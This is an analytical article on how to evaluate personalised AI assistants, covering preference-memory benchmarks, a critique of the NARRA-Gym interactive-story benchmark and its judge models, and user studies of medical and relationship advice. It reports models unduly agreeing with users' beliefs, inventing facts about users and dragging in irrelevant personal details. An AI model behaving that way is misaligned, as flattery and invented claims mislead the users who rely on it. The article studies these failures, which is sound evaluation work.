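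A score that rewards models for mentioning preferences can encourage this. RealPref's score for "preference awareness" depends on whether the answer mentions the preference it uses. An assistant that just recommends three step-free restaurants could therefore score lower than one that also explains, each time, that it has remembered that the user uses a wheelchair.

Yoon and colleagues, whose ten models could recall every preference, had them write formal messages for users who like jokes, emojis or nicknames. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Annotators had decided beforehand which preferences suited each message, leaving out cases on which people might reasonably disagree. For four of the models, these are the percentages of inappropriate and appropriate preferences that the messages reflected:

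| Model | Inappropriate ones used | Appropriate ones used | Inappropriate ones used after an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 49.8 | not tested |

The difference between the first two columns works much like the personalisation effect in the crossed test. Gemini's difference is only 2 points, so by default it applied preferences almost regardless of who would read the message. Mistral misused the fewest preferences, but mainly because it used fewer overall.

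The instruction cut Gemini's use of inappropriate preferences by 74 points and its use of appropriate ones by only 4, though Yoon and colleagues stress that it didn't remove the problem. Gemini can apparently detect most of the time that a joke doesn't belong in a loan application, but doesn't leave it out unless instructed to.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of facts about the user and a new request. In 200 cases the facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life, in another 200 they could lead the model to agree unduly with the user's beliefs, and in 100 they were useful. The median failure rate was 53% for bringing in unrelated facts and 98% for undue agreement.

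These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and requests that made other models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if at least one of three replies was bad. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of failing on each reply would fail 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). But the facts themselves clearly matter, because unrelated facts intruded far less often when the researchers swapped the lists between cases.

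The 100 cases with useful facts ensure that a model can't score well by ignoring what it has been told. GPT-4o brought in unrelated facts in 13% of cases, but failed to make full use of relevant ones in 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 brought in unrelated facts in 18% of cases and failed to make full use of relevant ones in 2%. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 4% and 23%. Which of the last two models is better depends on whether the user minds unrelated facts more than forgotten ones.

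*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compared models with and without memory systems, which store facts about a user and retrieve them later. On questions unrelated to the user's profile, GPT-4o mini's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references fell from 99.9 out of 100 without a memory system to between 38 and 78 with one. The 99.9 is almost guaranteed, since a model without memories has nothing personal to bring in. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting factual errors in the user's questions also fell, from 81 to between 38 and 44. This second drop is more informative, because a model can accept a false claim with or without memories.

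The memory systems often retrieved something even when nothing was relevant. The designers may have preferred retrieving irrelevant memories to missing relevant ones, but the model then has to ignore them. Hu and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for length, models' attention to the retrieved memories was more than twice their attention to the question.

Models also invent facts about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and had them write personalised content. Between 35% and 49% of their claims about the person went beyond the evidence. In a test with several turns, these guesses built up in the models' memories, and some models almost never removed them. This makes it harder to interpret tests such as HorizonBench, which reward a model for inferring what the user hasn't said. If a user mentions her father's hearing aids, a model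 can reasonably suggest a quieter restaurant, but it shouldn't permanently record that he no longer enjoys parties. An evaluator can distinguish reasonable inferences from invented facts by including cases where there is too little evidence and the model should ask or assume nothing.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried filtering the memories before the model saw them, keeping only facts whose text was similar enough to the request. With the strictest filter, the average rate of intrusive facts fell from 50% to zero and undue agreement from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to make full use of relevant facts rose from 20% to 97%.

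## A worked case: story quality and user experience in NARRA-Gym

A score labelled "user experience" may actually measure writing quality. A judge model that reads a moving story may well rate it as more helpful too, whether or not the story would have helped anyone. An evaluator therefore needs evidence of *discriminant validity*, meaning that two scores intended to measure different things don't simply measure the same thing.

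NARRA-Gym, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, is a good benchmark for trying this check. It tests models that run interactive stories. Huang and colleagues found instalments that sound good but never advance the plot, and they concluded that a model can write fluent stories and still do badly on user experience. They also published enough figures to test that conclusion.

### Mei's episode

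One of the benchmark's eight simulated users, or *personas*, is Mei, a 26-year-old Chinese doctoral student in computational biology. Her episode starts with a few sentences about how she feels. She is paralysed by her dissertation, scrolls on her phone for two hours whenever she opens the draft, hates herself for it, and thinks she might fail. Her answers to further questions become a short profile, which stays the same for the rest of the episode.

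The model under test then builds a story for her in five stages: the premise, the setting, the characters, the acts and the opening scene. At the fourth stage, an optional critic step scores the planned acts from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including novelty, tension and pacing. If the average is too low, another step rewrites the weakest acts.

Once the story begins, Mei can pick one of the offered choices or type anything. The software keeps her profile, a record of her emotions and decisions, and the state of the story, including the current goal, unresolved tensions and the latest turning point. Keyword rules update the state after each message, and a language model summarises the dialogue every three messages.

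The software also controls the pace. It doesn't intervene in the first four exchanges. At the fifth and sixth, the prompt encourages sharper developments. From the eighth to the thirteenth, it requires a concrete change, such as a new place or a revelation, and after that it steers the story towards an ending. If Mei makes the same choice twice within eight messages, or the characters keep repeating generic advice, the software forces a change of scene. If two successive summaries are identical and the next reply still changes nothing, the software changes the story directly, for example by adding a revelation or raising the stakes.

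Some errors never reach Mei. If the software can't read the model's reply, she sees a safe replacement text. If a memory update fails, the previous memory stays in place. The model can also make small interactive objects for the story, such as a letter or a map, and it gets a second try if an object is too similar to a recent one. Only a failure in an essential construction stage ends the episode.

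### How the judges and the participants scored the stories

Nine models each ran one episode with each of the eight personas, for a total of 72 episodes. Three judge models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then scored every episode from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions. Seven make up story quality: relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement, complexity and character shaping. The other four make up user experience: satisfaction, perceived quality, how much the process helped, and whether the user would want to use the system again.

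Twelve people also tried the models, starting from their own experiences instead of a persona's. They completed 80 episodes of about 20 minutes each, in groups of three to eight, without knowing which model was generating the story. They rated each episode right after finishing it and could adjust earlier ratings.

Huang and colleagues turned these ratings into rankings and combined them using a *Plackett–Luce model*, which gives every storyteller a strength. The chance that a storyteller comes first in a group is its strength divided by the group's total. Second place is then decided by the same rule among those that remain, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of the order A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3, or one in three. The fitted strengths are those that make the participants' rankings most likely. This method can combine rankings from people who tried different sets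 of storytellers, and it doesn't matter if one person gives higher marks than another.

The judges' averages were as follows. The last column is the plain average of the four experience dimensions in the same published table.

| Model | Story quality | User experience, as published | Average of the four experience dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
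| DeepSeek V4 | 3.20 | 3.04 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.17 | 3.07 | 2.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.14 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 2.43 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.68 | 2.60 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 2.05 |

The last two columns should match but don't. Huang and colleagues define the experience score as the average of four dimensions, but in all nine rows the published score equals the average of all eleven, to two decimal places. This looks like a calculation mistake. They also give each judge's average experience score for Sonnet's eight episodes (2.25, 4.09 and 5.00), which average 3.78, not 3.86.

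Story quality scores varied a lot between personas, from 1.38 to 4.52 for Opus and from 3.00 to 4.57 for Sonnet. Sara, a mother who hasn't slept for more than two hours at a stretch since her baby was born, had the lowest average score (2.49). Hye-jin, a film composer who can't finish a piece, had the highest (3.71). Huang and colleagues suggest that models respond better to creative block than to exhaustion and mixed feelings, where early reassurance can feel wrong.

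The human participants and the judges both put Sonnet first overall, with Opus close behind, but they disagreed about the middle of the ranking. Qwen3.5 and Doubao did better with people than with the judges on story quality, as did Gemini on user experience.

### Mei, David and what the user resists

Huang and colleagues read 65 of the stories to find out what still goes wrong when the writing is good. They then looked more closely at the eight by Sonnet, the highest-scoring model, together with the judges' written reports. Even the weak episodes were usually grammatical and consistent from scene to scene, but they often lacked *resistance-sensitive personalisation*, the ability to notice what a user doesn't want or isn't ready for, and to respect it while still moving the story forward.

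Mei's story was about the right subject, but it soon turned her shame and her inability to start into a problem of organising tasks, before she had any room to feel bad about them. Another student might have wanted a plan, but Mei's first message is mostly about hating herself.

David is a civil engineer whose daughter died in a car accident eight months ago. He functions at work but feels nothing, his wife wants him to talk about it, and he doesn't know what he wants. The prose in his episode was very good and the story dramatized his grief well, but one judge called the session almost unusable because it seemed to slide into the wrong character for him.

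Huang and colleagues counted several kinds of failure across the eight episodes. Missing the user's resistance, ignoring context, letting a scene stagnate and getting the tone wrong each occurred in six episodes, while giving advice too soon and contradicting an established fact each occurred in three. The best episode was Sara's, which mostly didn't soften her anger and exhaustion. She was the hardest persona for the nine models as a group, but Sonnet's episode with her scored 4.57.

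These cases show that a story can be well written and still miss what the user needs. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because there is only one transcript per persona and the researchers were looking for failures. The audit also isn't independent of the judges, because its main finding for each persona comes from their written reasons.

The judges also disagreed sharply about both cases. The highest and lowest experience scores for David's episode were four points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, so one judge gave a 1 and another a 5. The average implies that the third score was also close to 5. The example of a beautiful story that failed its user therefore depends on one judge out of three, though that judge may have been the only one to notice the problem. Mei's case is stronger because, although one judge again gave a 1 and another a 5, the third gave roughly 2.5.

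### Do the two scores measure different things?

The published averages don't separate story quality from user experience, because no model does much better on one than on the other. Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.997 and differ by only 0.04 to 0.16 points.

The two scores agree partly because seven of the eleven numbers in the published experience score are the story dimensions. But the correlation is still 0.98 when the experience score includes only the four experience dimensions. The gaps between the scores widen to between 0.12 and 0.44 points, but every model scores lower on experience, so the gaps mostly reflect stricter marking of those dimensions. The ranking hardly changes, with DeepSeek V4 dropping from third to fifth and GLM-5.1 moving just ahead of Doubao. For anyone choosing between these models, the experience score adds almost no information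 beyond the story score.

The individual personas don't provide much support for separating story quality from user experience either. The published averages imply a four-dimension experience score for each of Sonnet's episodes. David's is about 3.7, slightly above his story score of 3.57, although his episode is supposed to have good craft and poor fit. Mei's is about 2.8, compared with a story score of 3.00. Across the eight personas, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.94.

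A high correlation doesn't prove that the two qualities are the same. A more capable model may both write better stories and understand users better, in which case both scores would rise together even with a perfect judge. But the correlation has two other likely causes.

First, the definitions overlap. Relevance and empathy both count towards story quality, but relevance includes whether a reply addresses the user's current state, and empathy is about recognising the user's emotional needs. Perceived quality counts towards user experience, but it depends partly on whether the session is polished and coherent. None of the eleven dimensions measures fluency alone, so the benchmark can't directly test whether fluent models give users a poor experience.

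Some individual dimensions are more informative than the totals. Empathy correlates at 0.99 with the four-dimension experience score, but coherence correlates at 0.89, or 0.77 without Sonnet, which is far ahead on both. Opus is second on experience but only fourth on coherence. With nine models and eight episodes each, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that including empathy in the story score hides some of the separation that Huang and colleagues were looking for.

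The other reason is a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an episode shapes all eleven scores. Gemini's experience scores for Sonnet's eight episodes fit this explanation. They averaged 5.00, with full marks on satisfaction, quality, helpfulness and reuse for every persona, including Mei and David.

Similar patterns appear in other tests of judge models. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency were more closely related to one another than human experts' scores were. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined four judges on a popular benchmark with five criteria, including correctness and style, and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. These judges are now old, but NARRA-Gym's figures look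 much the same.

However, high correlations between sub-scores don't prove that there is a halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models mark 2,377 student essays and found that the raw correlations came mostly from real differences between the essays, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Some halo remained after accounting for essay quality, but its median fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when the judges scored each trait in a separate request. When judges and trained people marked the same traits of the same essays, there was no credible evidence that the judges had the larger halo, so replacing the judges with people wouldn't remove the problem by itself.

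### What the human rankings add

The human participants' ratings are better evidence that story quality and experience differ. Participants gave higher ratings than the judges did, and the gap was much larger for the experience dimensions than for relevance and coherence. Huang and colleagues think that a judge can tell from a transcript whether a story makes sense, but not whether it felt worth continuing. A surprise may mean more to someone whose own choice caused it.

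This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The largest and most consistent gap was in ratings of wanting to use the system again. People gave these ratings on a three-point scale and the judges on a five-point one, so the size of the gap depends on how the researchers converted one scale into the other. People might also be more generous about their own experience, which would raise every model's score without changing their ranking.

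The order of the models is more informative. The project's website, Narra·Gym's *Interactive Narrative Agent Evaluation*, has a preliminary table of eight models on all eleven dimensions. The numbers aren't explained, but many are below 1, which is impossible on the judges' scale, so they are probably the strengths from the human rankings. If so, the models' average strengths on story and experience have a correlation of 0.84. Doubao is ahead of Qwen3.5 on story (0.94 against 0.68) but well behind it on experience (0.63 against 1.16), and the judges' averages contain no similar reversal.

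Random error also lowers a correlation, though. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

where a reliability of 1 means that repeating the measurement would give the same result. If both human scores had a reliability of 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.84 / 0.85, or 0.99, and the separation would vanish. With only about ten episodes per model, the reliability could easily be that low. GPT-5.4's strength is 3.89 for satisfaction but only between 1.09 and 1.27 for the other three experience dimensions, which looks more like chance than a real difference.

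The correction shouldn't be applied in the same way to the judges' correlation of 0.98, because each judge gave both scores to the same episode. An error in a judge's overall impression probably raised or lowered both scores together and made the correlation too high.

The human rankings are therefore the best evidence in NARRA-Gym that user experience is separate from story quality, and the audit gives a plausible account of what that experience consists of, but neither is conclusive.

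### One run, three judges and a lot of repair

All three judges must have given Opus's worst episode low scores, because an average of 1.38 means none of them could have scored it above about 2.1. But NARRA-Gym ran each model only once with each persona, and models vary from run to run, so the low average may reflect the persona, Opus's usual behaviour with that persona, or chance.

Chance alone can produce a wide range. If personas made no difference and a model's scores varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 0.55, the best and worst of eight episodes would be about 1.6 points apart on average, which is Sonnet's range. Opus's range of 3.1 points would require a standard deviation of 1.1. The averages for Sara and Hye-jin are more reliable because each covers nine episodes.

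Huang and colleagues acknowledge that eight personas are few, and they plan to add more and to study live users. More personas would make the averages more representative, but only repeated runs can separate a persona's effect from chance.

It also looks bad that Claude Sonnet 4.6 won while serving as one of the judges, but this probably didn't decide first place. Gemini gave Sonnet an average of 4.92, and its next-highest average was 4.18, for GPT-5.4. The human participants preferred Sonnet too. Gemini's own stories came near the bottom even though it was also a judge. However, GPT-5.4-mini ranked Opus first, so the size of Sonnet's lead depends on the judge.

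In response to concerns about the judges, Huang and colleagues note that the three differ predictably, with GPT-5.4-mini strict and Gemini lenient, and argue that averaging cancels this out. Averaging would preserve the ranking if each judge added or subtracted a fixed amount, but Gemini also spreads the models out almost twice as much as GPT-5.4-mini does. Its averages for the nine models run from 2.64 to 4.92, compared with 1.39 to 2.68 for GPT-5.4-mini, so Gemini has the most influence on their order. Yet its experience scores don't distinguish between Sonnet's episodes, because it gives every one the maximum.

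They also argue that large disagreements help identify episodes that have good writing or a good fit, but not both. Mei's and David's episodes were among these. This is a sensible way to choose transcripts for people to read, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right.

The gaps in the middle of the table are too small to interpret. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that, on several benchmarks scored by judge models, two systems had to differ by between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5 before the difference could be distinguished from noise. NARRA-Gym wasn't one of those benchmarks, but DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 are only 0.06 points apart on story quality.

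When the software replaces an unreadable reply or adds a revelation to a stalled plot, the judges are scoring the model and the software together, which makes the scores harder to attribute. Huang and colleagues argue that formatting errors would dominate the comparison without these repairs. Earlier, simpler versions of the software also produced generic premises and repeated scenes. The repairs are reasonable for comparing storytelling, and the software logs them. But someone who plans to use a model without it needs to know how often the software intervened for each model.

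The pacing rules could cause some of the failures in the audit. By the eighth exchange, the software requires a concrete change whether or not Mei is ready for one, and the model can comply by turning her shame into a list of tasks. According to the audit, pacing intrusions also broke the mood in the episode of Raj, a burnt-out engineer. It's impossible to tell how much of the rushing comes from the model without also running each episode with the pacing rules switched off.

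### A design that could separate them

A better test would define the two scores separately. A craft score would cover the prose, the coherence of the plot and the characters, without reference to the user. A fit score would measure the story against a short list, written before the episode, of what this user wants and resists. Mei's list might include acknowledging her shame before suggesting anything practical, and not treating the dissertation as a scheduling problem. The test would drop "perceived quality", because it could belong to either score. Commitments in the plot could have a separate check, like the one Ma and colleagues built for NCP-Bench.

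The next step is to test the judges on rewritten transcripts, as before, but with some edits that change the fit instead of the style. Hu and colleagues did something similar with short texts, using 18 kinds of edit that each damage one quality and should leave unrelated ones alone. For Mei's story, an evaluator could make three new versions:

| Version of Mei's story | Craft score should | Fit score should |
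|---|---|---|
| Clumsier sentences, same events | Fall | Stay the same |
| A character hands her a timetable in the second exchange, in equally good prose | Stay the same | Fall |
| Different wording of the same quality, same events | Stay the same | Stay the same |

If the clumsier sentences also lower the fit score, the judge has a halo effect, measured by the size of the drop. The timetable edit matters just as much, because a judge that gives every episode a 5 would show no halo effect but would also miss real changes in fit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the strength and scope of a claim alone, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit made the claim go too far. People had decided beforehand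 which edits should change the verdict, and an evaluator should have people check the edits to Mei's story too.

Each judge should score one dimension per request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this to avoid halo effects, and Sunkavalli's results support it. Using different judges for craft and fit would be better still, because no single judge's impression could then affect both scores. The evaluator should also report the ranking with each judge's scores for models from that judge's own company left out. Asking which of two episodes suits Mei better may work better than asking for marks out of five, since *Ask Which, Not How Good* traces the limit on precision to scoring each item separately on a scale rather than to the judge models themselves.

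Five runs for each combination of model and persona would take 360 episodes instead of 72. If Opus scored around 1.4 in all five runs with one persona, it would clearly have trouble with that persona, but if it scored 1.4 once and about 4 in the other four, the problem would be reliability. A second set of runs without repairs or pacing rules would show what the software contributes. Whether or not those runs are done, the evaluator should publish the number of repairs for each model.

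In the human evaluation, different people should rate the experience and the writing. Participants would take part in an episode and rate how well it suited them, and readers who know nothing about the participant would rate the writing from the transcript. This removes the main way one person's enjoyment could raise both scores. Twelve participants are also too few for nine models. Collecting 30 ratings per model instead of about ten would reduce the random error in each model's average by roughly 40%.

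The evaluator can then calculate the correlation between craft and fit, corrected for reliability, across models and within each model's episodes. The within-model correlation matters more because it isn't affected by stronger models tending to do everything better. If it stays near 1, the benchmark should report one score instead of two. If it is clearly lower, and the timetable version of Mei's story loses points for fit but not for craft, the fit score is measuring something other than good prose.

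## Measuring effects on real users

To measure how an assistant affects its users, researchers have to study people and compare them with similar people who used something else. A transcript can show that Nadia's assistant booked a room at the top of a staircase, but not whether she would have noticed before Saturday or done better by ringing a few restaurants. If she keeps using the assistant every week, the transcripts also won't show whether she has stopped asking her cousins what they think.

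### Choosing the comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether people plan family events better when its assistant remembers earlier conversations. Comparing customers who have switched the memory on with customers who haven't could be misleading, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Someone who switches it on may already like the assistant more, or have more events to plan. With *random assignment*, the company uses a computer to choose at random who gets the memory, so only chance can make the groups differ at the start.

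The company also has to decide what each group should use, because each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| An assistant against whatever people normally use | Whether the assistant helps at all |
| An assistant with memory against the same assistant without it | What personalisation adds |
| The same people's first and last sessions | How people change with repeated use, mixed with anything else that changed in the meantime |

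Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, but the people who played customers in τ-bench were satisfied with many failed bookings. The company should also check whether the table suited the guests, and perhaps introduce a deliberate error to see who notices it.

A longer study can pick up habits that a single session can't, but more people drop out. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 would rate the assistant 8 out of 10 and 40 would rate it 3, so both groups average 6. If half of the unhappy people in one group leave before the final survey, that group's average rises to 6.75, although nobody in it is better off. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group. *More than Decision Support* (2026) reports on 25 of the 42 people recruited for a four-week study of patients using language models. Seven withdrew or lost contact. A sample of 25 is enough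 for detailed accounts of how patients use a chatbot, but not for estimating how common each use is.

### Medical advice from the same models, with and without people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

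The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and in another experiment had GPT-4o play the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
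|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the model made them less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which works out to at most about 48% of its responses.

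The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much was lost in conversation. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions. People named only 1.33 on average, and a model answering alone could easily name more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because it has only one right choice, and the gap on that measure is about 12 points.

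In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario, partly because people left out details. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In one case described in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

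Even when the model mentioned the right condition, many people didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

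Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than those for choosing care, because the models working without users got the level of care wrong more than 40% of the time.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, would have revealed the problem. A model sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions as scenarios where its users scored below 20%. The simulated patients did better than people, and their results were much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Bean and colleagues also fitted a line predicting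 people's scores on each scenario from the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points harder for simulated patients was also 10 points harder for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the level of care, and about zero or slightly negative for identifying conditions.

Participants described symptoms they had only read about, and someone actually in pain might remember to say where it hurts. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with the control group, because both groups read the same scenarios.

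The participants used the models between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* reports no overall improvement across 22 versions of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health service on 60 written cases. The service recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which argues that this result depends partly on the required answer format. Both tests used written cases without users, so they don't show whether people would now benefit more from a newer model.

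### Do scores without users predict results with them?

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, showed that the model that scores best on a test isn't always the best one to work with. Their framework, HALIE, records the whole interaction and the user's opinion of it as well as the final answer. They tested three versions of GPT-3 and another model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, on five tasks, including quiz questions and crosswords.

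On quiz questions about nutrition, the small TextBabbage was the least accurate model on its own but tied for the best results with users. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model on its own and Jumbo was the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. The researchers suggest that people may have used the models to look up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer.

These reversals were a minority of the results, and each subject had only six questions, so one or two odd questions could have caused a reversal. Over the whole quiz, people answered 69% of questions correctly with TextDavinci and 48–54% with the other models. TextDavinci also scored well when tested without users, so choosing it for those scores would have been a good decision.

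In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the same comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. For the main study, they recruited 650 people to answer some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without users, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average. With users, its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. Testing the models without users correctly predicted which would do better with them, but greatly overstated the difference.

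Chang and colleagues found two reasons for this. People left out parts of the question that the test always includes, which lowered GPT-4o's scores. They also sometimes noticed the chatbot's mistakes, and Llama made more of them. On mathematics, people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone, so its test score predicted their results well.

Letting the models answer in their own words, instead of with a single letter, made the test more realistic and reduced the average difference between their scores and their users' from 21 points to 10. But even the scores from these free-form answers were poor at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, their correlation with users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if random variation were the only source of disagreement.

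A language model can help people a lot if they know enough to use it well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one of the diseases, granulomatosis with polyangiitis, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know better than most of Bean's participants which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to take seriously.

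Experts can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with a model's help. The researchers deliberately included some cases in which the model's answer or citations were wrong, and didn't mention this in the invitation. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Reporting only the average improvement would have hidden this overreliance.

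### Five days of relationship advice

None of those studies shows how people change as they keep using a model. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries with someone or planning a difficult conversation.

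All participants filled in a long questionnaire about their life, personality and values, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of three chatbots. The baseline chatbot started afresh every day. The memory-based one received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations, and the survey-based one received a summary of the participant's questionnaire answers.

To separate the effect of repeated use from that of personalisation, the researchers fitted a model that can be written as

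rating = a + b × s + m + g × s

Here s is the number of earlier sessions, from 0 to 4. The baseline group starts at a and changes by b with each session. For a personalised group, m is the difference from the baseline group on the first day, and g is the extra change per session. If people feel closer to any chatbot they talk to every day, b will be positive and g will be about zero. If personalisation itself brings them closer, g will be positive. The full model also gives each person their own starting level and, where possible, their own trend.

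The table gives the changes as effect sizes (Cohen's d). Akbulut and colleagues calculated these by dividing each change by the standard deviation of the ratings around the model's predictions.

| Rating | Change per session, baseline (b) | Extra change with memory (g) | Extra change with survey (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
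| Intimacy of the conversation | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

All the changes in the baseline group were statistically significant. Of the extra changes, only the one in willingness to act on advice (0.05) was significant. Ratings of the chatbot's competence also rose (d = 0.15 per session), at a similar rate in every group.

On a seven-point scale, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points over the study. This is modest compared with the differences between people on the first day, which had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Average closeness was 4.16 in the baseline group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The margins of error are about a quarter of a point, so personalisation is unlikely to have raised closeness by more than a third of a point. Participants noticed the personalisation, rating both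 versions as much more personalised than the baseline (d = 0.67 and 0.79).

The evidence about personalisation is stronger than the evidence about repeated use. Random assignment makes the three groups comparable, but all of them used a chatbot, and no group wrote a diary or talked to a friend for five days instead. Some of the rise could come from participants getting used to the study. The listed topics also become more personal, moving from the ideals of a healthy relationship to a time when someone hurt the participant, which may be why the conversations felt more intimate.

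The baseline also differed from the personalised chatbots in more than its lack of personal information. On the first day, people were less willing to act on advice from the personalised chatbots than from the baseline (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the survey). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know about them so soon. But the memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers point out, both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the baseline. The published instructions also tell the personalised chatbots, but not the baseline, to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising. A better comparison would give every chatbot the same instructions and change only the information about the user.

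Participants may also have shared more than they realised. A language model counted the pieces of personal information in their messages, and the count rose faster in the memory group than in the baseline group (an extra d = 0.08 per session). The average counts were 3.34 and 3.04 respectively, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' ratings of intimacy didn't differ between the groups.

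At the end, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip, with a promised bonus for valid ones. They could copy suggestions from an AI assistant, half of which the researchers considered impossible. Personalisation made no significant difference to how many of the supposedly impossible suggestions participants copied (d = 0.05 and 0.07). This is a rough measure of overreliance because those suggestions include picking a lock and replacing a compass needle, both of which a paperclip can arguably do.

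The most worrying result is that after five days, participants in the baseline and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The difference from the baseline group was significant for experts (d = 0.29) but not quite for friends (d = 0.25). The researchers' explanation, which they didn't test, is that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a person. Because every group used AI, the decline in the baseline and memory groups could also come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

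The difference for experts was also the only effect of personalisation on the planned outcomes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers did not apply this correction to the differences in willingness to act on advice and in the amount of information shared, so some of these could be due to chance.

Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, a dropout rate of 9.75%, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then excluded seven for failing both attention checks, which left 992. Low dropout makes the results easier to trust, but participants were paid $20 an hour and had committed to all five days, while someone who found the chatbot annoying at home would stop using it.

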